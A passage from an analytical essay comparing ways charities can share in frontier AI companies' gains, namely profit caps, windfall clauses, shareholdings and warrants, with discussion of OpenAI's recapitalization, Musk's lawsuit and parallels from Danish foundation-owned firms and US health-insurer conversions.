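What a company would owe under the windfall clause depends most on how its value relates to its profit. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al.) calls a 20% profit margin unusually high, and even at that margin a company in the top bracket would take in at least half of the world's revenue. The imaginary company is also valued at only five times its yearly revenue, while Anthropic is worth about 30 times its own. At 30 times revenue, the imaginary company would have only $67 billion of profit at a $10 trillion valuation and would owe nothing. At $100 trillion it would owe about $5.5 billion a year, roughly a hundredth of the payment used for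 the table.

The clause also pays less if the world economy grows. If gross world product were $240 trillion, the clause's value at a company valuation of $100 trillion would drop from $14.3 trillion to $8.5 trillion. Such growth may well happen, since technology that made one company so valuable would probably make other people richer too.

The Foundation's tax filing is consistent with a warrant covering 10% to 24% of the original share count. At 24%, the stake and warrant together would be worth $2.6 trillion at a $10 trillion valuation and $32.8 trillion at $100 trillion. The warrant's size makes a large difference in dollars, but even at 24% the Foundation would receive far less than under the old cap.

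Dilution can make the warrant worthless. If the company doubled its share count over the fifteen years, the share price at $10 trillion would be exactly ten times the starting price, and the warrant would pay nothing. The 26% stake would fall to 13%. Dilution would not affect the windfall clause, which depends on the company's total profit.

The gap between the two rows for the 5% stake depends entirely on what Anthropic's board decides.

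The table also assumes that the company reaches each size regardless of which device it adopts, which critics of the cap dispute. At $10 trillion, charity would receive as much under the unchanging cap as it would from a 26% stake in a company worth $37 trillion. Replacing the cap with that stake would therefore have to make the company nearly four times as valuable for charity to receive the same amount.

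### Whether the 2019 cap would have bound by now

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Whether they would have reached that limit depends on the company's value when they invested, which OpenAI never announced. People discussing the cap online have assumed $3 billion or less. Sacra's figures suggest about $1 billion, since Khosla Ventures' $50 million investment still amounted to 5% of OpenAI at the time of the planned $86 billion share sale. That estimate already accounts for dilution up to then.

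The current value is the most recent price, given in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The table shows what the first investors' stake would be worth on paper, as a multiple of what they invested, if they held ordinary shares, both with no dilution and after dilution had halved their percentage ownership.

| OpenAI's valuation | Entry at $1 billion | Entry at $1 billion, half lost to dilution | Entry at $3 billion | Entry at $3 billion, half lost to dilution |
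| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion (October 2025) | 500 | 250 | 167 | 83 |
| $852 billion (March 2026) | 852 | 426 | 284 | 142 |
| $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | 1,250 | 625 | 417 | 208 |

If the cap rose by 20% in 2025 and again in 2026, it would now be 144 times the original investment, and every figure in the bottom row is above that. The least favourable case was below the cap in October 2025 and almost exactly at it in March. So the first investors' returns have very probably passed the cap on paper, and may have done so before OpenAI removed it.

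Microsoft was in a similar position. Its claim was due to end at $92 billion, or about $110 billion after one yearly increase, and the shares it received in October 2025 were worth $135 billion.

OpenAI had paid its investors nothing, so the cap would have limited only the value of their claims. At the October 2025 valuation, Khosla's 5% would have been worth $25 billion as ordinary shares, ignoring any dilution since the earlier sale. A claim capped at 120 times the investment could never have paid more than $6 billion. The other $19 billion would have belonged to the nonprofit, which would have had to wait for OpenAI to pay it out.

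These comparisons use prices that investors paid for uncapped shares, or for claims they expected to become uncapped. If investors had expected the caps to stay, the later rounds might have happened at lower prices or not at all.

### Whether 100 times was always too low

Some commenters argue that a cap of 100 times was too low from the start. They point out that the best venture investments and listed stocks have returned between 1,000 and 10,000 times the money invested, and that Mike Markkula's early investment in Apple would have returned more than 3,000,000 times if he had never sold. They argue that a cap of 10,000 times would have been reasonable, and that if AGI creates almost unlimited wealth, even 1,000,000 times would be a small part of it.

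The history is a poor guide to whether the capped bet was attractive to investors in 2019, because Markkula's return is one of the largest ever and nobody can pick such investments in advance. An investor who wanted to triple their money on average needed only a 3% chance of reaching the 100x cap, even if every other outcome paid nothing. Anyone who made 100 times their money in seven years would have earned about 93% a year. Investors accepted the terms, which is the most direct evidence that the cap was high enough.

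Higher caps would also have left the nonprofit with very little. For an investor who entered at a $3 billion valuation and was not diluted, a cap of 10,000 times would start to limit returns when the company was worth $30 trillion. A cap of 1,000,000 times would have let Khosla's $50 million return $50 trillion. That would be a small share of AGI's benefits only if those benefits were many times current world output.

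The commenters have a better case about the later rounds. Investors who bought in at a valuation of $852 billion and accepted Microsoft's multiple of seven would have reached their limit when the company was worth about $6 trillion, ignoring dilution. A cap that suited a $50 million investment in 2019 might have made it impossible to raise $122 billion in 2026, because investors would have been supplying far more money with less chance of an enormous return to make up for the risk.

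### Why a high valuation may trigger nothing

A valuation is the price investors put on payments they expect in the future. Most of the devices wait for something else.

| Device | What has to happen | What the charity then gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit cap | The company pays out more than the capped claims | Cash |
| Windfall clause | Yearly profit passes 0.1% of gross world product | Cash |
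| Shareholding | The company pays a dividend, or the charity sells shares | Cash |
| OpenAI Foundation's warrant | The share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years | Shares |
| Additions to Anthropic's fund | The share price stays 50% above the last milestone, and the board agrees | Shares |

Anthropic had a market value of $1.27 trillion on its first day of trading but a loss per share, according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*. A windfall clause would have collected nothing from it, and a profit cap would have had no distributions to limit. The growth rule for Anthropic's own fund came much closer to being triggered. EconoTimes reported that the shares reached $123.18 on 3 December, about 1% short of the first milestone, though they would still have to stay above it for months.

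Suppose the imaginary company is worth $10 trillion and spends all $400 billion of its annual profit on new computers. It would have no cash to distribute, so under the old cap neither the investors nor the nonprofit would get anything.

The amount owed under the windfall clause depends on accounting. A company spreads the cost of a computer over its working life. If the computers last five years, only $80 billion of the first year's spending counts as a cost that year, so the company reports a profit of $320 billion and owes $2 billion under the clause, although it has spent all its cash. By the fifth year of this spending, it deducts the full $400 billion, and if revenue has not grown, it reports no profit and owes nothing. Researchers' salaries normally count as a cost immediately, so a company that reinvested in research would stop owing money under the clause sooner.

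O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to discourage unnecessary spending of this kind while letting signatories keep investing enough to compete. It is hard to do both, because a company building data centres to avoid a donation can have the same accounts as one building them because it expects more customers. In one variant in their report, the charity would hold a special bond that turned into shares once the company earned windfall profits, so the company would at least not have to find the cash.

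A shareholding has an advantage here, because the charity can fund grants by selling shares to other investors. It can do this even if the company reinvests everything and pays nothing to shareholders, as long as other people want the shares.

Selling so many shares would be difficult. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing, the largest ever, raised $81 billion from 980 million shares. A foundation would need about 26 sales of that size to turn a $2.1 trillion stake into cash. It could spread them over decades, but then it would be exposed to a fall in the price and might miss the years when the money was most useful. Investors might also see heavy selling by the company's controlling foundation as a bad sign. The table's figures for the stakes are therefore probably more than a charity could spend.

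### What a capped share is worth

A capped share is an ordinary share minus any gain above the ceiling. If X is what an ordinary share would pay for each dollar invested and m is the cap:

capped payment = X − (the amount by which X exceeds m, if it does)

Take an investment with a 70% chance of paying 0.5 times the money, a 25% chance of paying 10 times and a 5% chance of paying 1,000 times. On average, the uncapped share pays:

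0.70 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 52.85 times the investment

With a cap of 100 times, the last term falls from 50 to 5 and the average falls to 7.85. The cap changes the result in only 5% of cases, but it removes 85% of the average value because nearly all of that value came from one unlikely outcome.

| Cap | Average payment for each dollar invested |
| --- | --- |
| None | $52.85 |
| 100 times | $7.85 |
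| 20 times | $3.85 |
| 7 times | $2.45 |

An investor could lose most of the expected gain to the cap and still have good reason to invest, because an expected return of 7.85 times the money is excellent if the odds are right. An investor who thought the chance of a 1,000-fold return was much smaller than 5% would mind the cap less, because they would expect to lose less to it. Complaining about a high cap therefore suggests that an investor sees a meaningful chance of returns above it.

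A cap that starts at 100 times the investment and rises by 20% a year passes 1,000 times in the thirteenth year. If a payout of 1,000 times the investment comes after that, a capped share pays the same as an ordinary share.

These averages treat a dollar as equally useful in every outcome. Most investors would value the 1,000-fold outcome less than the arithmetic suggests, since they would already be very rich if it happened, but a donor may value it more than the arithmetic suggests.

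### What a cap means for donors

Some donors invest in AI companies to have money to give away if AI progress is fast, which in the example is the 5% chance that the shares return 1,000 times the investment. A donor who put in $100,000 would then have $100 million with ordinary shares and $10 million, or 90% less, with capped ones. If the shares return 10 times the investment, the donor has $1 million either way.

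The missing $90 million goes to the nonprofit that holds the residual. If the donor thinks each of the nonprofit's dollars does half as much good as one of their own, they would value the outcome of the $100,000 at $55 million instead of $100 million. If the nonprofit spends better than the donor would, the cap increases the good done.

That comparison is the right way to judge whether a company should have a cap, but it is misleading for a donor deciding whether to buy an existing capped share. The nonprofit receives the excess no matter who owns the share, so the donor's purchase adds only the capped part. In the example, the capped part is still worth buying at $1, but at $8 a donor would do better to buy uncapped shares in another company that gains from fast AI progress, such as a chipmaker.

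A rich foundation also changes where a donor's own money is most useful. In the hypothetical $10 trillion company with a cap that never rises, the foundation has $7.7 trillion, so another $10 million for the same causes would add very little. The OpenAI Foundation is starting with health and AI resilience, and donors who care about those can expect it to cover a good part of the need if it sells enough shares in time. It may be much less willing to fund critics of OpenAI or research that argues for slowing the company down, so donors who want to support that work have more reason to keep money of their own.

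For someone buying today, a cap of 100 times would matter very little. Anthropic is already worth about $2 trillion, so the investor would reach the cap only if the company were worth $200 trillion, ignoring dilution. Even at $100 trillion, the investor would have no more than 50 times the original money. A cap of seven times would matter a great deal, because it would bind at $14 trillion. Only employees and investors who acquired shares when these companies were small could expect a return of 1,000 times, and much of the money that donors hold in AI shares is theirs.

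Neither company now caps its shareholders' returns. A donor who owns Anthropic stock instead faces dilution from the company's Public Benefit Fund, but even eleven full additions would reduce the value of each existing share by only about 20%. The donor would keep most of the gain if progress were fast.

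## How limits are changed, avoided and enforced

Investors have little reason to oppose a limit they never expect to reach. As the company becomes more valuable, the limit costs them more, and they can offer more to have it removed.

### A small bargaining example

Suppose a company's investors hold capped claims that can pay them $200 billion in total, and a nonprofit holds the residual. The company has a 90% chance of paying out $100 billion over its life, all of it to the investors, and a 10% chance of paying out $2 trillion, of which the investors get $200 billion and the nonprofit $1.8 trillion. On average, the investors' claims are worth $110 billion and the residual is worth $180 billion.

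The investors could offer the nonprofit a guaranteed sum now, perhaps in shares, to give up the residual. They gain on average if they pay less than $180 billion. The nonprofit might accept far less than that, because the residual has a 90% chance of paying nothing and because a charity's first billion dollars usually does more good than its thousandth. If the good it can do rises with the square root of its budget, a guaranteed $18 billion is worth as much to it as a 10% chance of $1.8 trillion. Any price between $18 billion and $180 billion would suit both sides. If the company's best outcome were $20 trillion instead of $2 trillion, the range would be $198 billion to $1.98 trillion, so the investors would have about eleven times as much to gain from a deal.

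The investors can also threaten to withhold new money. Suppose the company's chance of the $2 trillion outcome would then fall from 10% to 4%. The residual would lose $108 billion of its average value, but the investors' claims would lose only $6 billion, because the cap already limits their share of that outcome. With a cap, therefore, at least the existing investors would lose little by carrying out the threat. The threat would also reduce the lowest price the nonprofit might accept from $18 billion to about $3 billion.

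The nonprofit's directors have their own reasons to settle. They will never receive the residual themselves, and if they refuse a deal, they may soon face a cash shortage and a staff revolt. Most of the people who would benefit from the residual do not know about it.

Mowshowitz argues that strong forces will keep pushing to take away "unnatural" control or profit interests, and that resisting them is a losing battle in the long run. If investors had a 10% chance each year of getting a limit removed, the limit would have about a 21% chance of lasting fifteen years.

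A nonprofit could protect itself by giving up its power to sell the residual, or by making any sale depend on a court's approval. Either step would also make it harder to correct a cap that really was leaving the company short of money.

### Consent, amendment and new money

OpenAI's caps were terms in contracts, so the parties could change them by agreement. The investors stood to gain, and the nonprofit's board consented.

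A limit in a corporation's charter is harder to change. In Delaware, the board must propose an amendment and the holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it. A class of shareholders whose rights the change would harm usually gets its own vote, and a charter can set a higher threshold. Since 2020, Delaware has let a public benefit corporation become an ordinary company by a simple majority vote instead of two-thirds. OpenAI Group would also need the Foundation's approval to change its mission. Anthropic's trust also has some protection, although the founders may be able to override it with the employees' support.

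Investors have the most bargaining power when the company needs new money. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the text of a January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit, lists the most Microsoft could receive from its three main investments: $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019, $12 billion on $2 billion in 2021, and $60 billion on $10 billion in 2023. The limit fell from 20 times the investment to 6, as OpenAI had said it would. But the 20% annual rise came from the 2023 contract, so OpenAI loosened its cap in the same deal that brought in its largest investment up to then. If the rise applied only to that contract's $60 billion, Microsoft's total limit would have reached about $404 billion after ten increases, compared with $570 billion if it applied to the whole $92 billion.

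Later investors wanted the caps gone altogether:

| Round | New money | Condition | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | Investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI had not restructured | Two years, so October 2026 |
| Spring 2025 | Up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank | The round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured | 31 December 2025 |

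OpenAI completed the recapitalization two months before SoftBank's deadline.

The 2024 condition was probably a weak threat by then. The $6.6 billion was only 1.3% of OpenAI's value in October 2025. Those investors had bought at a valuation of $157 billion, so a refund would have made little sense for them, as Mowshowitz argued.

SoftBank's condition was more serious, because OpenAI did not yet have the money. The $20 billion at stake was more than OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. However, SoftBank had agreed to invest at a valuation of $300 billion, so its $20 billion would have bought shares worth about $33 billion at the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. Withholding the money would have meant giving up a paper gain of $13 billion. SoftBank might still have withheld it, since the $500 billion valuation assumed that the restructuring would go ahead.

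OpenAI's managers had wanted a change before either round. According to FindLaw, Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft in February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT. One of its aims was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". A charity can lose its US tax exemption if it serves private interests too much. That rule is meant to protect charities, but the plan used it as a reason to take control away from one. The funding conditions are therefore good evidence that investors pressed for the change and set its timing, but weaker evidence that they caused it.

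### Getting around a limit without changing it

A company can avoid paying out by reinvesting its profits. A nonprofit then keeps its right to the residual but receives no money from it in the meantime. OpenAI had never made a distribution, so its nonprofit was bargaining over possible future payments. Its directors might have found it harder to give up an annual payment that already supported schools or hospitals.

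An investor can sell a capped claim before the limit applies. The sale replaces an early investor who has already made money with a buyer who has a strong interest in removing the cap. Anyone who bought Khosla Ventures' early stake for close to its maximum payout, for example, could gain little unless the cap were removed.

A company can also pay investors in other ways, such as through supply contracts. For example, an investor due a third of all payouts might also sell the company computing. If the investor raises its price by $3 billion before the cap applies, it loses $1 billion in payouts and gains $2 billion overall. Once every investor has reached the cap, the investor loses no payouts by raising the price, and the nonprofit bears the whole $3 billion.

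Microsoft had contracts of this kind with OpenAI. Press reports before the recapitalization put its share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%. At that rate, Microsoft would receive $10 billion a year on annual sales of $50 billion, even after reaching its limit as an investor. In October 2025 OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. There is no evidence that Microsoft overcharged, and OpenAI needed the computing, but an outsider would find it very hard to tell a fair price from a slightly inflated one.

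Compensation raises the same problem. An employee whose capped units have reached their limit could receive a bonus instead, which the company would deduct before calculating its profit. A company competing for scarce researchers could easily justify the expense.

Ordinary shares protect a charity better against these methods. If a charity owns 22% of a company and a supplier overcharges by $3 billion, the charity loses $660 million and the other shareholders lose $2.34 billion, so they also have reason to object. If a nonprofit instead holds the residual after everyone else has reached their caps, it bears the whole loss and the other shareholders don't have that reason to object.

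Finally, the owners can move the assets to another entity. After creating a partnership in 2019, OpenAI transferred to it "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property and all the employees. In 2023 a new company, OpenAI Global, LLC, replaced the partnership as the vehicle for investors. The caps stayed in place after both changes, but the nonprofit, which had owned the technology outright, now held a claim that would largely be paid after other people's. A company could similarly avoid a windfall clause by selling its technology to a firm that had not signed one.

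### Who can go to court

A limit is only as strong as the right to enforce it, and for most of these devices very few people have that right.

| Promise or duty | Who can sue | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A charity's use of its assets and powers | The attorney general, and sometimes a director or donor | The attorney general may have other priorities |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | California's attorney general | A future attorney general could agree to end it |
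| A public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests | Shareholders with a large enough holding | Judges give directors wide discretion |
| A profit cap, warrant or windfall clause | The parties to the contract | The parties may prefer to renegotiate |
| A voluntary pledge | Usually nobody | There is no contract |

The attorneys general have unusually good access to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain notes that senior executives must be available to meet them at least every quarter, and a committee of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. When OpenAI gives notice of a transaction that would reduce the Foundation's rights, the attorneys general can hire experts to examine it at OpenAI's expense. They could also go to court if the Foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who were undermining the mission. But they are elected officials with many other duties,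 and they may hesitate to act against OpenAI when a $25 billion data centre can create jobs in their state.

Delaware's public benefit law leaves enforcement to shareholders. To sue over the balancing duty, they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Before Anthropic's listing, its shareholders needed a 2% stake, which would now cost about $30 billion. Since the listing, about 18,000 shares are enough. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders need the full 2%, worth about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation. Few holders other than the Foundation, Microsoft and SoftBank could reach that threshold alone.

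A lower threshold is of limited help to the public, because only investors can sue, and they are more likely to complain that a company sacrificed profit for its mission than the reverse. A charity or critic could buy $2 million of Anthropic stock to sue, but the directors would win if they were informed and had no personal interest in the decision, unless no sensible person could have approved it.

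Contracts depend on the parties' willingness to enforce them. If OpenAI Group refused to honour the Foundation's warrant in 2040, the Foundation would have to sue a company that shares most of its directors. Mowshowitz doesn't expect the warrant to pay anything, given how the nonprofit fared in 2025. That seems too pessimistic, because if the directors let a right worth hundreds of billions of dollars lapse, the attorneys general would have a much simpler case than a dispute over the value of the old residual.

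### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, as a donor, tried to enforce OpenAI's original promises. He gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020 and argued that the gifts created a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use property for the charitable purpose a donor specified. He sued in a California state court in early 2024, dropped that case, and filed again in federal court in August.

Musk then asked the court to stop the restructuring while the case went on. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025, in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*. Part of his request concerned a claim that OpenAI had told investors not to fund its competitors, including his company xAI. She gave little weight to his evidence for this, three newspaper articles. She called the evidence on the main question, whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, a "toss-up", as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block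 OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports. Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, points out that no contract or gift agreement recorded any restrictions.

The ruling was only a partial victory for OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers offered an early trial because of the public interest, and agreed that using public money to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes "significant and irreparable harm", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that she was inclined to block OpenAI's plan to leave the nonprofit's control if Musk could prove that a trust existed.

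In May 2025 the judge dismissed the claims Musk had brought on the nonprofit's behalf, because he no longer held a position that entitled him to represent it. He could continue only with his own claims.

OpenAI asked the judge to end the case without a trial in January 2026. It argued that donors cannot enforce a charitable trust, and that Musk had in any case given the money through intermediaries. She rejected both arguments. The California Supreme Court decided in 1964 that people with a special interest in a charitable trust can sue to enforce it, as the attorney general can, and she held that a donor who sets the terms of a gift has such an interest. A gift can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for an institution's general purposes. Musk said he had set the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source, and she left it to a trial to decide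 whether he had.

The evidence included Greg Brockman's private notes from November 2017, written after he and Altman had assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In 2018 Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed two of the three remaining claims against Microsoft and let Musk pursue the third, that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its duties.

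Musk changed his demands just before the trial. In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) complained that in January he had sought more than $100 billion from the nonprofit for himself, but in April he wanted the money to go to the nonprofit instead. He now also wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and undo the recapitalization. OpenAI replied that under California law only the attorney general, a director or enough of a charity's members can ask a court to remove a director. It also quoted Musk's own expert, David Schizer, as saying he was concerned with "earlier" restructurings, not the 2025 transaction. This is OpenAI's account, but the dates and quotations come from the court record.

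The trial began on 27 April 2026, two days after Musk dropped his fraud claims. On 18 May, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Fortune (2026) reported that the claim against Microsoft also failed. The Decoder (2026) reported that the verdict form shows the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

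The timing rule is an obstacle for donors when an organisation changes gradually. A donor who sues at the first sign of change may have little harm to point to, but waiting until the harm is obvious may make the suit too late. Musk had early warning, because Altman sent him draft terms for the partnership in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. But Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him the details of the cap or told him that nearly all the nonprofit's assets had moved.

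California's attorney general has much longer to sue, because the state allows ten years for lawsuits over charitable property. That period would end in 2029 for the 2019 transfer and in 2035 for the recapitalization. The January ruling on donors' rights may also help someone who has a written gift agreement and sues promptly, although other courts don't have to follow it.

### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

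OpenAI's experience covers only a few years. Denmark has a much longer record of foundations controlling companies, including several of its largest, such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. A founder typically gives the foundation shares with extra votes, which the founder cannot take back, and writes a charter that the foundation can change only with the authorities' approval.

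Foundation-owned companies seem to do at least as well as others. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that those on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than other listed companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and had more stable ownership. Founders may have been more likely to give away companies that were already strong, so foundation ownership may not explain all of these results.

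*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) compared 113 foundation-owned companies and found higher profits where there was more distance between the foundation's managers and the business, for example because different people sat on the two boards. OpenAI's arrangement looks poor by this measure, since its two boards have nearly the same members. But the study measured profit, and a foundation meant to restrain a company might need distance for other reasons.

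Danish foundations use their power over companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground in the American market for weight-loss drugs, the foundation forced out the chair and most of the independent directors. This is strong evidence that a charity with a minority of the shares can control a very large company. But the foundation wanted to make the company compete harder, and there is less evidence of foundations accepting large losses for a public purpose.

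Their limits can also be loosened when a company needs capital. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter required it to own a majority of the brewer's share capital. In 2007 the foundation changed the charter to require only a quarter of the capital and a majority of the votes, and Carlsberg later sold new shares to pay for a takeover. The foundation gave up part of its economic claim but kept control, much as OpenAI's nonprofit did in 2025.

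Like these companies, OpenAI has a charity that appoints the board and owns a large minority stake. But most of the Danish companies were profitable when their founders gave them away and could pay for their own growth, so outside investors had little bargaining power. OpenAI loses money and has to keep raising more from investors. The Danish record is less relevant to Anthropic's trust, which earns no income from shares and has no dividends to protect.

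### What charities received when insurers and hospitals converted

Since the 1980s, many American health insurers and hospitals that began as nonprofits have become for-profit companies. The law generally required the owners to set aside the value of the charity's assets for charitable use, and most disputes were about how much those assets were worth.

Blue Cross of California is the closest parallel to OpenAI. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. It argued that it had not converted to a for-profit and therefore owed the public nothing. Regulators disagreed, and in 1996 two new foundations received a total of more than $3 billion. In both cases, the charity got far more than the company had first suggested because state officials pressed for it. But WellPoint's daily share price showed roughly what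 the nonprofit's holding was worth, whereas OpenAI's residual had no market price and its value depended on outcomes nobody could estimate well.

Regulators have also refused a deal outright, as Maryland's insurance commissioner did in 2003 when he blocked the sale of the nonprofit insurer CareFirst to WellPoint for about $1.3 billion. He found that CareFirst's board had not obtained a fair price, and executives had stood to receive large bonuses from the sale. CareFirst remained a nonprofit and stayed in business. An AI company might not survive a refusal as easily because, unlike an insurer, it needs tens of billions of dollars in new capital to keep up with its competitors.

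A good price doesn't guarantee that the money reaches the intended people. When Empire Blue Cross converted in New York in 2002, a state law sent 95% of the charity's share to the state, largely to fund raises for health workers, and only 5% to a foundation. Promises about conduct can be harder to track than money. The hospital company HCA bought Mission Health, a nonprofit system in North Carolina, for about $1.5 billion in 2019 and promised to maintain certain services. In December 2023 the state's attorney general sued, accusing HCA of breaking its promises on emergency and cancer care. OpenAI's safety commitments are vaguer than a promise to keep a cancer unit open, so breaches would be harder to prove.

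### Did the limit fail at OpenAI?

OpenAI removed its profit cap before it had limited any payment, which fits the bargaining example well. Another reading is that the nonprofit turned a doubtful claim into one of the largest charitable endowments in history.

The negotiations partly support this reading. In February 2025, soon after the reports of a $30 billion stake, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI rejected the bid, but the offer would have made the lower price hard to defend. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, called the final outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal. Even Mowshowitz was reasonably happy with the control rights.

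He replies that the first proposal is the wrong comparison, and likens the deal to talking a mugger down from all your money to half of it. Compared with what OpenAI promised in 2019, the nonprofit gave up most of its claim on extreme success, probably for less than it was worth. He also fears that giving up financial rights leads to giving up control later.

Both readings can be right. The cap failed to keep extreme profits from investors, but OpenAI still had to pay to remove it because the nonprofit had a legal claim to the excess. The attorneys general could also challenge the price. If the cap had been only a company policy, with no charity entitled to the excess, OpenAI could have dropped it without paying anyone.
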